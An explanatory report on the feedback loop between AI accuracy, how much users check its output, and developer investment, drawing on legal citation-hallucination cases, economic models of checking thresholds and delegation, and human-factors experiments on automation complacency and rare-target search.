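# How rising AI accuracy affects user checking and developer effort

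## What is the feedback loop between accuracy, checking and developer effort?

A more accurate AI system gives its users less reason to check its output, and a developer whose users rarely check may have less reason to spend money on keeping the system accurate. This creates a feedback loop. Researchers have tested the effect of accuracy on checking many times, but they have studied the effect of checking on developers mostly through mathematical models.

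Suppose a lawyer subscribes to an AI research tool and asks it for cases that support her argument. Some of the citations it returns are false, meaning that the case does not exist or that it holds something else. The figures in this example are invented for illustration. In the first year one citation in ten is false, in the second one in twenty, and by the fourth one in a hundred. Looking up a case and reading the relevant page takes her ten minutes, and when a citation is false she notices nine times out of ten. In the first year she catches a false citation about once in every 11 checks, so each catch takes a little under two hours. In the fourth year each catch takes about 111 checks and more than 18 hours. Many sensible people would stop looking up every case at some point between the first year and the fourth.

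Real tools have not improved this smoothly. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave the same 92 legal drafting prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT models and looked up the more than 8,000 citations they produced. The share of false citations was about 25% with the earliest models (GPT-3.5), 1.23% with the best version of mid-2024 (GPT-4o), and 6.57% with the later GPT-5.1. The lawyer, who spends ten minutes on each citation and catches nine in ten false ones, would have needed about 45 minutes to catch one false citation from the earliest models, 15 hours with GPT-4o, and just under three hours with GPT-5.1. Newer models also put more citations into each document, so checking a document can take longer even as the error rate falls.

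Tools built for lawyers also make mistakes. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) cites an evaluation in which commercial legal research tools gave false information on 17% to 33% of queries. However, a critic in LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* considers that evaluation badly out of date.

### The terms, and what can go wrong for the lawyer

The *error rate* is the probability that an AI output is wrong, and accuracy is one minus the error rate. *Checking* is the effort a user makes to find out whether an output is right before relying on it. The *catch rate* is the probability that a check finds an error when the output contains one. The lawyer's catch rate is 90%.

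A single catch rate is a simplification, because some errors hide better than others. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from legal briefs and set an AI agent running on GPT-5 to find them. It found 83.2% of the misrepresented holdings but only 52.8% of the wrong page references. (That is an AI checker, of course. A careful lawyer might do better or worse.)

An *uncaught error* is an AI error that the user acts on, either because she didn't check or because her check missed it. The *stake* is what she then loses. Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) describes a New York trademark suit in which a lawyer filed a brief citing 60 cases, 14 of which did not exist. He had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but had never checked the citations himself. The court found the 14 false cases, but they still count as uncaught errors because he had already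 acted on them. After he filed more false citations, the judge entered a default judgment against his client and later ordered him to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs.

The case shows how much can be at stake, but it does not show an accurate tool making a user complacent. At an error rate of 14 in 60, checking is clearly worth the ten hours that all 60 look-ups would take at ten minutes each.

Last, *developer effort* is investment that lowers the error rate but that users cannot observe directly, such as cleaning the data or testing more before release.

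### The three links

The link from accuracy to checking depends on the user having some idea of the error rate and weighing the effort of a check against the harm it is likely to prevent. Below some error rate, a check is no longer worth the effort. The link also depends on the rest of her situation staying the same, which it may not. A lawyer who comes to trust her tool may start using it for more important filings, and the higher stakes are a reason to keep checking. The effort of checking plausibly matters in practice. Liu and colleagues point to several court matters in which lawyers said they had not checked AI citations carefully because they lacked time.

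Less checking can reduce what an error costs the developer. A lawyer who finds a false case can complain, demand a refund, cancel her subscription or warn her colleagues. If she never checks, she does none of this. This assumes that errors affect the developer mainly through users who find them. But opposing counsel and judges also find false citations, sometimes publicly. Demir mentions a federal court that in October 2026 reviewed filings whose author admitted taking propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. The law could also make the developer pay for the harm that uncaught errors do, in which case less checking makes an error more expensive for the developer.

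The link from that cost to developer effort assumes that a developer spends on accuracy until further spending would no longer pay for itself. It also depends heavily on buyers being unable to see that effort. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, model an expert, such as a lawyer, who buys an AI system, can pay to check its advice, and may harm a client by following bad advice. When the expert alone is liable for that harm and buyers cannot see how accurate the system is, the developer invests nothing beyond the freely available technology, because it could not charge more for an improvement. If buyers can see the accuracy, the same liability rule produces the efficient level of investment, because the developer can charge for the improvement.

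A published and believable error rate would give developers much of the incentive to avoid errors that user checking provides, because users could reward accuracy without having to catch errors themselves.

### Why the basic loop corrects itself

Suppose the tool's error rate has fallen to one false citation in a hundred and the lawyer has nearly stopped checking. Complaints stop, so the vendor moves its engineers to other features, and the error rate rises back to one in twenty. Catching a false citation now takes her less than four hours instead of 18, so checking is worth her time again. She starts checking and complaining again, which gives the vendor a reason to move the engineers back.

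This is negative feedback, as in a thermostat. Higher accuracy leads users to check less. When users check less, the developer loses less from each error and so puts in less effort, which lowers accuracy. Only the first of these links reverses the direction of the change, so the loop counteracts the original rise in accuracy. It can offset part of an improvement in the technology, perhaps a large part, but does not by itself tend to turn the improvement into a collapse.

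Such a loop may settle at an *equilibrium* (game theorists call it a Nash equilibrium), a combination of choices in which neither side could do better by changing only its own choice. For example, the lawyer might look up one case in five while the vendor holds false citations at three in a hundred, with neither able to gain by putting in more or less effort. An equilibrium is not necessarily a good outcome, and it may not last. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, prefers to treat these resting points as locally stable habits, which users abandon when they notice errors too often.

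A downward spiral requires a further cause. One possible cause is fading skill. A lawyer out of practice checks more slowly and misses more, so checking may not be worth her time even after errors have risen. Another is outdated beliefs. The lawyer decides how much to check based on what she believes the error rate is, and she learned that rate mainly by checking. If she stopped checking in the year the tool was most accurate, she may still assume that accuracy long after the vendor has cut back its effort. Hila describes such a pattern, "throughput lock-in", in which users who care mostly about volume take fluent and confident output as a sign of quality and discover the hidden errors late.

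Some people do hold mistaken beliefs about AI accuracy. In September 2026 the New Mexico Supreme Court fined a defence lawyer $5,000 over a brief in a murder appeal that contained invented testimony. According to The Straits Times' *ChatGPT invented fake police testimony in murder appeal*, he had presumed that ChatGPT would produce "a bulletproof summary". His case isn't evidence of a spiral, though, because he seems to have overrated the system from the start. A spiral requires users whose beliefs were once right but became outdated.

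A self-reinforcing loop can also push accuracy up. If the developer pays for the harm from uncaught errors, it puts in more effort when users check less. Higher accuracy then reduces checking, and less checking raises accuracy further. Each of these two links reverses the direction of change, so together they amplify the original increase. Checking declines in this loop too, but because the system is improving.

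### Errors that stay hidden after use

Whether the loop matters for a given product depends on how its errors come to light. Economists distinguish *experience goods*, whose quality shows on use, from *credence goods*, whose quality stays hidden even afterwards. A restaurant meal is an experience good. A car repair is the usual example of a credence good: the car runs again, but the owner cannot tell whether it needed the new part. (Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the term in 1973.)

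The lawyer will notice some faults in her research tool just by using it, such as slowness or dead links, and the vendor will hear about them whether or not anyone checks citations. But she may file a brief with a false citation, win or lose on other grounds, and never learn that the case was worthless. Ten minutes of checking would have revealed the error, so the citation is not strictly a credence good. Checking matters so much in the feedback loop because it is the main way customers discover such errors and become disappointed with the tool.

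Some false citations are also easier to expose than others. A search is enough to show that a case does not exist, but someone has to read a real case to discover that it does not support the claim it is cited for. Both kinds are common. Demir reports that a public tracker listed 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026, and that 933 of the total involved a real authority cited for a proposition it does not support.

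Such counts don't show the error rate or the share of errors that go uncaught. The researcher Damien Charlotin, who maintains a database of such decisions, generally includes a case only if the court or tribunal found or implied that a party had relied on made-up material. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) draws the "somewhat chilling" conclusion that the known cases are only those in which someone got caught and the court reported it. A rising count could mean more errors, more use of AI or more vigilant judges.

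### Where the idea comes from

The oldest idea behind this feedback loop is the inspection game, in which one side chooses whether to comply with a rule and the other chooses whether to devote resources to an inspection. Game theorists developed it in the 1960s for arms control, asking how an inspector allowed only a few visits should use them against a state that might cheat. Economists later applied it to tax authorities and taxpayers. Separately, human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, worried that pilots and plant operators monitor automation poorly when it seldom fails. Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is the classic account of this problem.

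Economic models of AI quality and human effort date from about 2020. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) considers an employer who has a worker and an AI. The AI identifies the best project with probability *E*, and the worker can exert effort to identify good projects independently. If the AI has the final say, the worker's findings count only when the AI fails to identify the best project, so the benefit of a little more effort is (1 − *E*)*b*, where *b* is what the worker gains from the project he likes best. The worker therefore exerts less effort as *E* rises. Athey, Bryan and Gans call this the temptation to "fall asleep at the wheel", and it can be strong enough that the employer does better with a less reliable AI. This resembles the lawyer's problem, but the worker investigates for himself instead of checking the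 AI's answer, and the employer chooses the AI's quality directly, so there is no outside developer to motivate.

The loop still has no settled name, and most papers cover only one or two of its links. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) uses the term *incentive collapse* to describe how, as AI improves, paying people for the accuracy of their AI-assisted work loses its power to motivate them. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) examines a worker's choice between verifying AI output and passing it on unchecked. Neither paper includes the developer. *Agentic AI and Hallucinations* (2025) starts with a provider whose effort to verify answers rises with the share of customers who lose a great deal from a wrong one.

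Two papers come closer to modelling the full loop. De Chiara and colleagues include all three links in one model, but their developer and expert interact only once, so neither can learn, forget or form habits. *Trust or Check?* (2026) has users and creators of AI systems interact repeatedly, and defines trust as monitoring less often when monitoring is costly. That definition comes from earlier work such as *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (2025), in which the players had symmetrical roles. *Trust or Check?* applies it to a game where one side builds the system and the other decides whether to monitor it.

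## When is it rational to stop checking a more accurate system?

We assume for now that the error rate stays the same whatever users do, so we can ignore the developer. A user then only has to decide whether to check each output.

Write *p* for the error rate, *m* for the catch rate, *L* for the stake and *k* for the cost of a check. A user who relies on an output unchecked loses *L* with probability *p*, so her expected loss is *pL*. If she checks, she pays *k* for certain. She also still loses *L* when the output is wrong and her check misses the error, which adds *p*(1 − *m*)*L*. Checking is the cheaper choice when *k* + *p*(1 − *m*)*L* is no more than *pL*, and this simplifies to

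*pmL* ≥ *k*.

The left side is the average loss that a check prevents, and the right side is the cost of the check. The two are equal when the error rate is *p** = *k*/(*mL*), the *checking threshold*. Below this threshold, a check costs more than it is expected to save.

Suppose a tax preparer uses an AI system to fill in returns (the figures here are invented). Checking a return takes $8 of her time and catches 80% of errors. An uncaught error costs her $1,000 in refunded fees and rework, so her threshold error rate for checking is 8/(0.8 × 1,000), or 1%. The error also costs the client $2,000 in penalties, but the preparer leaves this out of her decision because she does not pay it.

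| Error rate | Her best choice | Uncaught errors | Her expected cost | Client's expected cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | check | 0.40% | $12.00 | $8.00 | $20.00 |
| 1.1% | check | 0.22% | $10.20 | $4.40 | $14.60 |
| 0.9% | don't check | 0.90% | $9.00 | $18.00 | $27.00 |
| 0.4% | don't check | 0.40% | $4.00 | $8.00 | $12.00 |

Uncaught errors fall as the system improves, until its error rate reaches 1%. She then stops checking, which had caught four errors in five, and uncaught errors jump from 0.2% to 1%. The error rate has to drop below 0.4% before fewer errors get through than when it was 2%.

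### An old rule from factories

The statistician W. Edwards Deming proposed nearly the same rule for factories deciding whether to inspect incoming parts. As Baudin (2017) recounts, Deming's rule in *Out of the Crisis* (1986) was to inspect every part if the defect rate is above a threshold and none if it is below. The threshold is the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of accepting a defective one. This equals *k*/*L*, the checking threshold for an inspector who catches every defect.

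Papadakis, who worked in manufacturing quality, stressed in 1985 that Deming's criterion assumes continuous monitoring with control charts, which are running plots that show when a process has drifted. A factory could stop inspecting parts because it was still monitoring the machine that made them. A tax preparer who stops checking returns has no such chart unless she keeps one, and the formula doesn't count what she would learn from a check about the current error rate. In several of Papadakis's examples, the process did not improve enough for a long time, and full inspection had to continue indefinitely.

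The threshold also differs greatly between users and tasks. *Alignment Debt* (2025) lists reasons AI answers are harder to verify in poorer places, including intermittent connections, expensive mobile data and paywalled reference works. If a check cost the preparer $24 instead of $8, her threshold would be 3%. For a business client with $10,000 at stake in her return and the same $8 check, it would be 0.1%. So even if each user stops checking abruptly, users in a large group will stop at different times, and the average rate of checking will decline smoothly.

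*The Checking Problem* (2026), on AI in regulated firms, treats the cost of checking as a more important limit than the frequency of errors. When a tool copies fields out of a document, checking is much cheaper than doing the work, so the tool pays for itself even if someone reviews every output. When the work is mostly judgement, checking can cost nearly as much as deciding, and the tool doesn't pay for itself if every output is reviewed. The paper advises buyers to ask vendors whether a system can detect when it is wrong and whether its citations can be traced. In the terms used here, both features would lower *k* or raise *m*. Either change lowers the threshold, so users would keep checking at higher levels of accuracy.

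### Why the user gains while more errors get through

When the error rate falls from 2% to 0.9%, the preparer stops checking and her expected cost falls from $12 to $9. She loses $5 more to uncaught errors on average but saves the $8 cost of checking. Her decision to stop is not a mistake or a form of complacency she would regret.

This holds well beyond the example. When the error rate falls, the user can always carry on exactly as before, checking the same outputs with the same care. That behaviour now costs her no more than it used to, because there are fewer errors to suffer from. If she changes her behaviour, she does so because something else is cheaper still. Her lowest achievable cost therefore cannot rise. (This is a claim about averages. A particular user can still be unlucky on the one return she didn't check.)

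The client's expected loss, however, rises from $8 to $18, and the total for the two of them rises from $20 to $27. If the preparer counted his $2,000 loss as her own, her threshold would be 8/(0.8 × 3,000), or about 0.33%, and she would still check at 0.9%. At that rate, a check would leave her only 80 cents worse off and save the client $14.40 on average. He could pay her a dollar to check, provided he could tell whether she had, or a court could make her liable for his penalties.

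So with correct beliefs and a fixed technology, better accuracy never hurts the user herself. But "fixed technology" has to include how well she checks, which is a stronger assumption than it looks. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), which argues for limiting how much AI output people accept in high-loss fields, points out that human inspectors disproportionately miss rare targets. Suppose the error rate falls from 2% to 1.5%, and the preparer's catch rate falls from 80% to 70% because she so rarely sees an error. Checking is still her best choice, but its cost to her rises from $12 to $12.50. The argument fails here because her old behaviour no longer works as well as it did.

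Mistaken beliefs can also make her worse off. Suppose the error rate falls from 3% to 2%, but the preparer hears so much about the new version that she believes the rate is 0.9%. She stops checking, and her expected cost rises from $14 with the old version, whose error rate she judged correctly, to $20 with the new one.

People can overrate an AI system by counting the same evidence twice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a person who combines her own information with an AI recommendation. If she weighs both correctly, an informative recommendation can never make her decisions worse on average, since she could ignore it. But it can make them worse under *correlation neglect*, where she treats the AI as an independent source even though it drew on the same evidence she did. For example, suppose a doctor and an AI both rely on one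 blood test that is right 80% of the time. If they agree and she treats their judgments as independent, then starting from even odds she will feel about 94% sure, when the test supports only 80%. She might well skip a second test that would have been worth doing.

Amin and colleagues find that the effect of a better AI depends on how much its evidence overlaps with the person's. When the overlap is moderate, a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse and a sufficiently strong one makes them better. When the overlap is high, the person with the AI always does worse than the better of the two would do alone.

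The user can lose in one more way, if the developer responds to the lack of checking by spending less on accuracy.

### When users can check a little less

Most people check partially, by skimming or by looking up half the figures. A simple model lets the user choose the probability *x* of catching an error, which takes effort *Kx*²/2, where a larger *K* means checking is harder. Because *x* is squared, raising the catch rate takes little effort at first, and each further gain takes more than the last.

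Her expected cost is *Kx*²/2 + *p*(1 − *x*)*L*. Raising *x* slightly costs her *Kx* and saves her *pL* per unit, so her best choice is *x* = *pL*/*K*, or 1 if that figure is above 1. Halving the error rate halves the share of errors she catches. The rate of uncaught errors is *p*(1 − *x*), which is

*p* − *p*²*L*/*K*.

This curve starts at zero when *p* is zero, peaks at *p* = *K*/(2*L*), and returns to zero at *p* = *K*/*L*, where she catches every error. At the peak she catches half the errors, and *K*/(4*L*) of all outputs are uncaught errors. The figures below use *K* = $40 and *L* = $1,000.

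| Error rate | Share of errors caught | Uncaught errors | User's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 100% | 0% | $20.00 |
| 3% | 75% | 0.75% | $18.75 |
| 2% | 50% | 1.00% | $15.00 |
| 1% | 25% | 0.75% | $8.75 |
| 0.5% | 12.5% | 0.44% | $4.69 |

The user's cost falls with each row of the table, consistent with the general argument. Uncaught errors rise at first because her checking falls faster than the error rate. Once the error rate is below 2%, she catches so few errors that her checking can't fall much further, so further improvements in accuracy reduce uncaught errors and benefit everyone.

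Better accuracy raises the number of uncaught errors only over part of the range, and only if users cut back their checking quickly enough. In general, the share of errors they miss has to grow proportionally faster than the error rate shrinks. A firm that makes its staff check every output to a fixed standard would see no such rise, as long as they could keep to the standard. The model doesn't show where any real system lies on the curve. Someone would have to measure *K* and *L* as well as the error rate to find that out.

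For AI agents that carry out a task in many steps, the question becomes how often to check. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) model this choice. Each step has its own probability of being right, and once the agent makes a mistake, every later step counts as wrong. At each checkpoint, the user checks whether the work looks right. If it doesn't, she returns to the last point she approved, goes through the steps one by one to find the first error, corrects it and waits while the agent redoes the rest. An algorithm works backwards from the end of the task to find the checkpoints that minimize the total time.

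In this set-up, the stake grows with every step since the last check, because there is more to search and more to redo. Higher accuracy therefore lengthens the gaps between checks. An agent that gets 90% of steps right has a 10% chance of having gone wrong after one step, while one that gets 99% right takes about ten steps to reach the same risk. Zhou and colleagues interviewed eight people who had supervised agents and found that they were content to confirm less often when accuracy was high. They then tested the model's checkpoints with 48 people, who finished tasks 13.54% faster than when they checked only at the end, and 81% preferred the checkpoints. The experiment fixed the agent's accuracy for each task, so it supports the timing of the checks but doesn't measure how people respond to a more accurate agent.

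### When being wrong alone is worse than being wrong with the AI

In the models so far, the user cares about the outcome and the effort of checking. *Working with AI* (Lagziel and Tsodikovich, 2024) shows that accuracy can suffer even when checking takes no effort, if the user also cares whether the AI was right.

In Lagziel and Tsodikovich's model, a person must decide which of two states is true, such as whether a patient is healthy or ill. Suppose 60% of such patients are healthy, and a doctor's own reading of the case is right 80% of the time. She also sees the AI's verdict before she decides. One sensible way to use both, which they call the *guided* strategy, is to declare the patient ill only when her reading and the AI's verdict both indicate illness. If the AI is right 75% of the time, this strategy gives the correct answer 81% of the time, which is better than either alone.

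But suppose she gets 1 for a correct decision, −1 for a wrong one when the AI was also wrong, and −3 for overruling the AI when it was right. (Lagziel and Tsodikovich express the payoffs as a ratio, and these are one set that gives the 0.5 in their example.) If the AI's reading is "ill" and hers is "healthy", the odds are still two to one that she is right when the AI is 75% accurate. But overruling it gains her 2 if she is right and loses her 4 if she is wrong, so both choices have the same expected payoff. If the AI is any more accurate than that, she does best to follow it every time and ignore her own reading.

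Her decisions are then only as accurate as the AI, so the share of correct ones drops from 81% to 75% when the AI improves slightly. Lagziel and Tsodikovich call this point the *dependency threshold*. The AI's accuracy has to reach 81% before patients are as well off as they were just below the threshold. The doctor loses nothing at the threshold, where her expected payoff is 0.5 under either strategy, and with these payoffs it keeps rising as the AI improves. Patients are worse off because a wrong decision harms them whether or not the AI made the same mistake.

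The drop occurs only because her payoff also depends on whether the AI was right. If the extra reward for being right alone equals the extra penalty for being wrong alone, the ratio is 1 and the two effects cancel. She then uses both opinions until the AI is about 86% accurate, when following it is just as good, and there is no drop. How common unequal payoffs are is an empirical question, but a hospital, for example, might punish a doctor more for wrongly overruling the software than for wrongly following it. Lagziel and Tsodikovich suggest changing the liability for errors or the reward for correct decisions so that the decision maker puts accuracy first.

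If the doctor gains more from being right alone than she loses from being wrong alone, a small increase in her own skill can also lower accuracy by leading her to ignore the AI too early.

### When workers choose whether to use the AI at all

A worker can often do a task herself instead of checking the AI's output or passing it on unchecked. In *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, the worker decides whether to delegate the task and, if she does, how much effort to put into verifying the result. More effort catches more errors but puts a growing burden on her. When she finds an error, she has to redo the task by hand and may get it wrong.

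The cost of fixing an error raises the checking threshold. In the tax example, fixing a caught error cost nothing. If it took $200 of the preparer's time, catching an error would save her only $800. Her threshold would rise from 1% to 1.25%, so she would stop checking sooner as the system became more accurate.

In the basic model, the worker delegates all of her work or none of it, because her payoff is linear in the share she delegates. She therefore does the work manually, delegates and verifies, or delegates without verifying. A slight change in the AI or in her skill can move her from one of these regimes to another.

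In the paper's main example, the worker gets 75% of tasks right and the AI gets 65%. A success is worth 8 to the worker and 14 to the employer, and a failure is worth −6 to the worker and −12 to the employer. The employer counts only 30% of the worker's effort against its own payoff. The table shows the results of the paper's formulas for two workers, one who cannot spot AI errors and one who is good at spotting them. Each would spend 1.25 units of effort doing a task by hand.

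| | AI gets 65% right | AI gets 70% right |
|---|---|---|
| Worker who cannot spot errors | does the task herself; 75% right; worth 7.1 to the employer | delegates unchecked; 70% right; worth 6.2 |
| Worker who is good at spotting errors | delegates and catches 49% of errors; 78% right; worth 8.0 | delegates and catches 45% of errors; 80% right; worth 8.6 |

The better AI makes the first worker's output worse, even though her choice is sensible for her and raises her own payoff from 3.25 to 3.8. She benefits from the saved effort, while most of the harm from extra failures falls on the employer, who is in the same position as the tax preparer's client. The second worker also puts in less effort, but the improvement in the AI more than makes up for it. If worker and employer had the same payoffs, access to the AI could not lower the worker's value to the employer, for the same reason that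 the preparer is never worse off.

Greater skill at checking can also lower the share of correct results. On the model's scale of ability, a worker at 0.25 does this task by hand and gets 75% of results right. At 0.26, she finds it just worthwhile to delegate and check, but her checks are weak and the share of correct results falls to 71%.

The paper also considers workers who misjudge the AI's accuracy. If the AI gets 65% right and the first worker believes it gets 70%, she delegates when she should not. Her payoff falls from 3.25 to 3.1, and her value to the employer from 7.1 to 4.9. Workers who underrate the AI do more of the work manually, which avoids some of the harm but also forgoes some of the gain.

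None of this has much empirical support yet. The paper fits the model to one clinician, using 38 cases from a study of chest X-rays. She got every finding right in 44.7% of cases alone and 39.5% with the AI, which got 36.8% by itself. However, the authors calculate her payoffs by assuming that she verified the AI's output the optimal amount, and then conclude that she would do best not to delegate at all. They present this as an illustration of how to estimate the parameters from data, not as a test. The model also treats skill at checking as fixed, so workers neither learn nor get out of practice.

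The paper examines a remedy called a *verification reward*, in which the employer pays the worker for her effort in checking. In its example, the payment covers a fifth of the cost of that effort. More workers then verify what they delegate, and fewer produce worse output with AI than without it.

However, the reward can make some workers less valuable to the employer. Suppose two workers have the same modest ability to spot errors, 0.25 on the model's scale. The first is slow, needing 2.5 units of effort to do the task by hand, and already delegates it to the AI. With the reward, the share of AI errors she catches rises from 15% to 24%, and her value to the employer rises from 5.8 to 6.2 after paying for the reward. (Her value would be higher still, 6.75, if she had no AI.) The second needs only 1.25 units and was doing the task by hand. With the reward, she delegates and checks instead,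 and her value falls from 7.1 to 6.5. An employer would want to offer the reward only for tasks that workers already delegate, and would need a way to see how carefully they check.

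## What do experiments on monitoring reliable automation show?

People often miss the failures of an automated system that has worked steadily for a while, especially when they are doing other tasks at the same time. Human-factors researchers have seen this in simulators since the early 1990s. They call it *automation complacency*, monitoring a system less well than the situation requires. Researchers have disagreed since about 2000 over how much monitoring a situation does require.

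Most of the experiments recorded only whether a person noticed each failure, which depends on how often she looked and on her catch rate when she did. Someone who noticed 40% of failures may have been looking elsewhere during the other 60%, or may have looked at them and seen nothing wrong. The threshold formula has separate terms for how often a person looks and for her catch rate, so it matters which one an experiment changed.

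### Automation that never varies

A team led by the psychologist Raja Parasuraman ran the classic experiments. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people operated a flight simulation on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes in more detail what appears to be the 1993 paper's main experiment.

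The 24 adults in the study did three tasks at once. They kept a drifting target centred with a joystick and pumped fuel between tanks to hold two of them at a set level. They also watched four gauges for pointers that had shifted off centre, though a computer did most of this work. When the computer detected a malfunction, a red light came on and the computer corrected the fault in four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds to notice and press a key before the gauge returned to normal by itself.

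Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions. In the constant group, the computer caught 14 of the 16 (87.5%) in every block for half of the people and 9 (56.25%) for the other half. In the variable group, it alternated between those two rates every ten minutes. The team expected constant reliability to make people less watchful. They drew on the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of *premature cognitive commitment*, a fixed view of a device that someone forms when first encountering it and that routine then reinforces.

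The two groups did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes, but the variable group noticed significantly more failures in all 11 later blocks. Its detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the constant group's stayed low.

This is the most famous result in the field, but it does not show that people check less when a system is more accurate. Within the constant group, people whose computer missed two malfunctions per block noticed about the same share as people whose computer missed seven. That is odd if people weigh the cost of a glance against what it is likely to find. To catch everything, someone has to glance at the gauges every ten seconds or so. With the more reliable computer, about one such glance in 30 finds a failure, and with the less reliable one about one in nine. The authors called the result somewhat surprising too. (With 24 people split between four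 schedules, though, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.)

The experiment does show that steadiness matters. Outside the laboratory, steadiness and accuracy tend to go together, since a tool that is wrong once in a thousand uses looks much the same from one month to the next.

For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the automation off without warning, so people had to catch all 16 malfunctions in each block themselves. The constant group improved but never caught up with the variable group. People who had stopped looking were slow to discover that they now needed to, which looks like a small case of the outdated beliefs that could keep users from checking after a developer has cut back its effort.

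In the 1993 paper, however, people whose only task was monitoring detected failures very efficiently, whatever the pattern of reliability. The problem therefore seems to come from competition for attention. Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey gave attention the central role in their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which attributes complacency to an interaction between the person, the situation and the automation.

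Later experiments had mixed results on how much the level of reliability matters. Singh, Tiwari and Singh tested 120 non-pilots on a similar simulation and found more complacency when reliability was high and constant. *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019) had 96 people monitor several automated displays with reliabilities of 70%, 85% and 95%. Participants noticed a similar share of the failures on each display, and eye tracking showed that they divided their attention about equally. A heavier workload made detection worse. But participants saw all the displays side by side, so the experiment is weak evidence about someone whose only tool improves over several years.

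### Systems that almost never fail

Even the better computer in the 1992 experiment missed a malfunction every five minutes, which would be alarming in a real cockpit. *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems* (Bailey and Scerbo, 2007) reports two studies at what Bailey and Scerbo considered realistic levels of reliability. People flew a simulated aircraft by hand while watching several displays for failures. Their monitoring got worse as reliability rose and as they gained experience with the system. This result bears much more directly on the claim that accuracy reduces checking than the 1993 result does.

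Bailey and Scerbo also tested whether people could detect a single failure over three sessions. In their 1996 paper *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, Robert Molloy and Parasuraman had reported that people were less likely to notice a single failure late in a session than early in one. Such experiments are closer to real use, but each participant provides only one result, so the estimates are rough unless the sample is large.

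Most users of a very reliable system may have no failure to learn from. Slides published by the National Academies, the US scientific advisory body, describe a "black swan" failure that occurs 0.1% of the time across all users and never for the typical user. If each use independently has a 0.1% chance of failing, about 90% of people who use the system 100 times will see no failure.

Bailey and Scerbo found that trust rose with reliability while monitoring fell. Bailey's dissertation, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring* (2004), appears to cover the same studies. In it, he adds that people who reported more trust and confidence in automation, and more frequent use of it, monitored worse. Trust may have reduced their monitoring, but poor monitoring could also have increased their trust, because people who look less see fewer failures and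 so have less reason to distrust the system.

### Why people who do look miss rare errors

In the experiments described so far, people may have missed failures because they were not looking. In visual search experiments, people look at every image and still miss some targets. They miss a larger share when targets are rare, which psychologists call the *prevalence effect*.

Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner showed in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005) that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Their participants looked for tools in cluttered images, a task meant to resemble screening luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did.

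The table gives their results with two calculations added. The last column is the checking threshold for the tax preparer from the earlier example, who pays $8 per check and loses $1,000 per uncaught error. It assumes her catch rate is the same as that of Wolfe's participants.

| Images with a target | Targets missed | Targets missed per 1,000 images | Preparer's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 35 | 0.86% |
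| 10% | 16% | 16 | 0.95% |
| 1% | 30% | 3 | 1.14% |

The threshold rises because a less effective check saves less money. Suppose that 1% of the returns contain an error and a check costs $8. If the preparer caught 93% of errors, a check would save her $9.30 on average, so checking would be worthwhile. If she catches only 70%, it saves her $7, and she does better not to check. Rarer errors therefore make each check less useful both because there are fewer errors to find and because she finds a smaller share of them. Tax returns differ from luggage images, and nobody has measured her catch rate, but the direction of the effect is clear.

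The third column shows that the number of missed targets still fell, from 35 to 3, because targets became 50 times rarer while the share that people missed rose only about fourfold. The number would have fallen to 0.7 if the share missed had not risen. The prevalence effect in this experiment is far too weak to make uncaught errors rise as a system improves, at least among people who keep checking everything.

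Professionals show the effect too. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary workload of a hospital's screening service over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read just those 100 cases in one session, so that half the cases had cancer, they missed 12%. Wolfe and other colleagues found a similar effect among newly trained airport screeners.

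Some of these misses may be slips in responding rather than failures to see the target. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff let people correct their last answer, and many of the misses disappeared. Participants had got used to pressing "no target" and often realised a moment too late that there was one. In later experiments, Wolfe's group found the effect harder to eliminate. Still, someone who approves AI output by clicking the same button hundreds of times could make the same kind of slip.

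Missing more rare targets can also be a reasonable response to the odds. Suppose a vague shape in an X-ray image is five times as likely to appear when a bag contains a weapon as when it does not. If half of all bags contain weapons, this one does with a probability of 83%. If one bag in a hundred does, the probability is about 5%. A sensible screener needs stronger evidence before she calls a target in the second case, and she will miss more weapons as a result. (She may still be wrong to wave the bag through, if a missed weapon is much worse than a needless search.)

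### Is it a mistake to look less?

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki similarly argued in 2000 that missing an automation failure does not prove complacency. An operator with several instruments to watch cannot look at them all at once, and she should look least often at those that seldom fail. Even if she divides her attention optimally, she will sometimes be looking at one instrument when another fails. To prove complacency, researchers would have to show that she checked the failed instrument less often than an optimal monitor would have.

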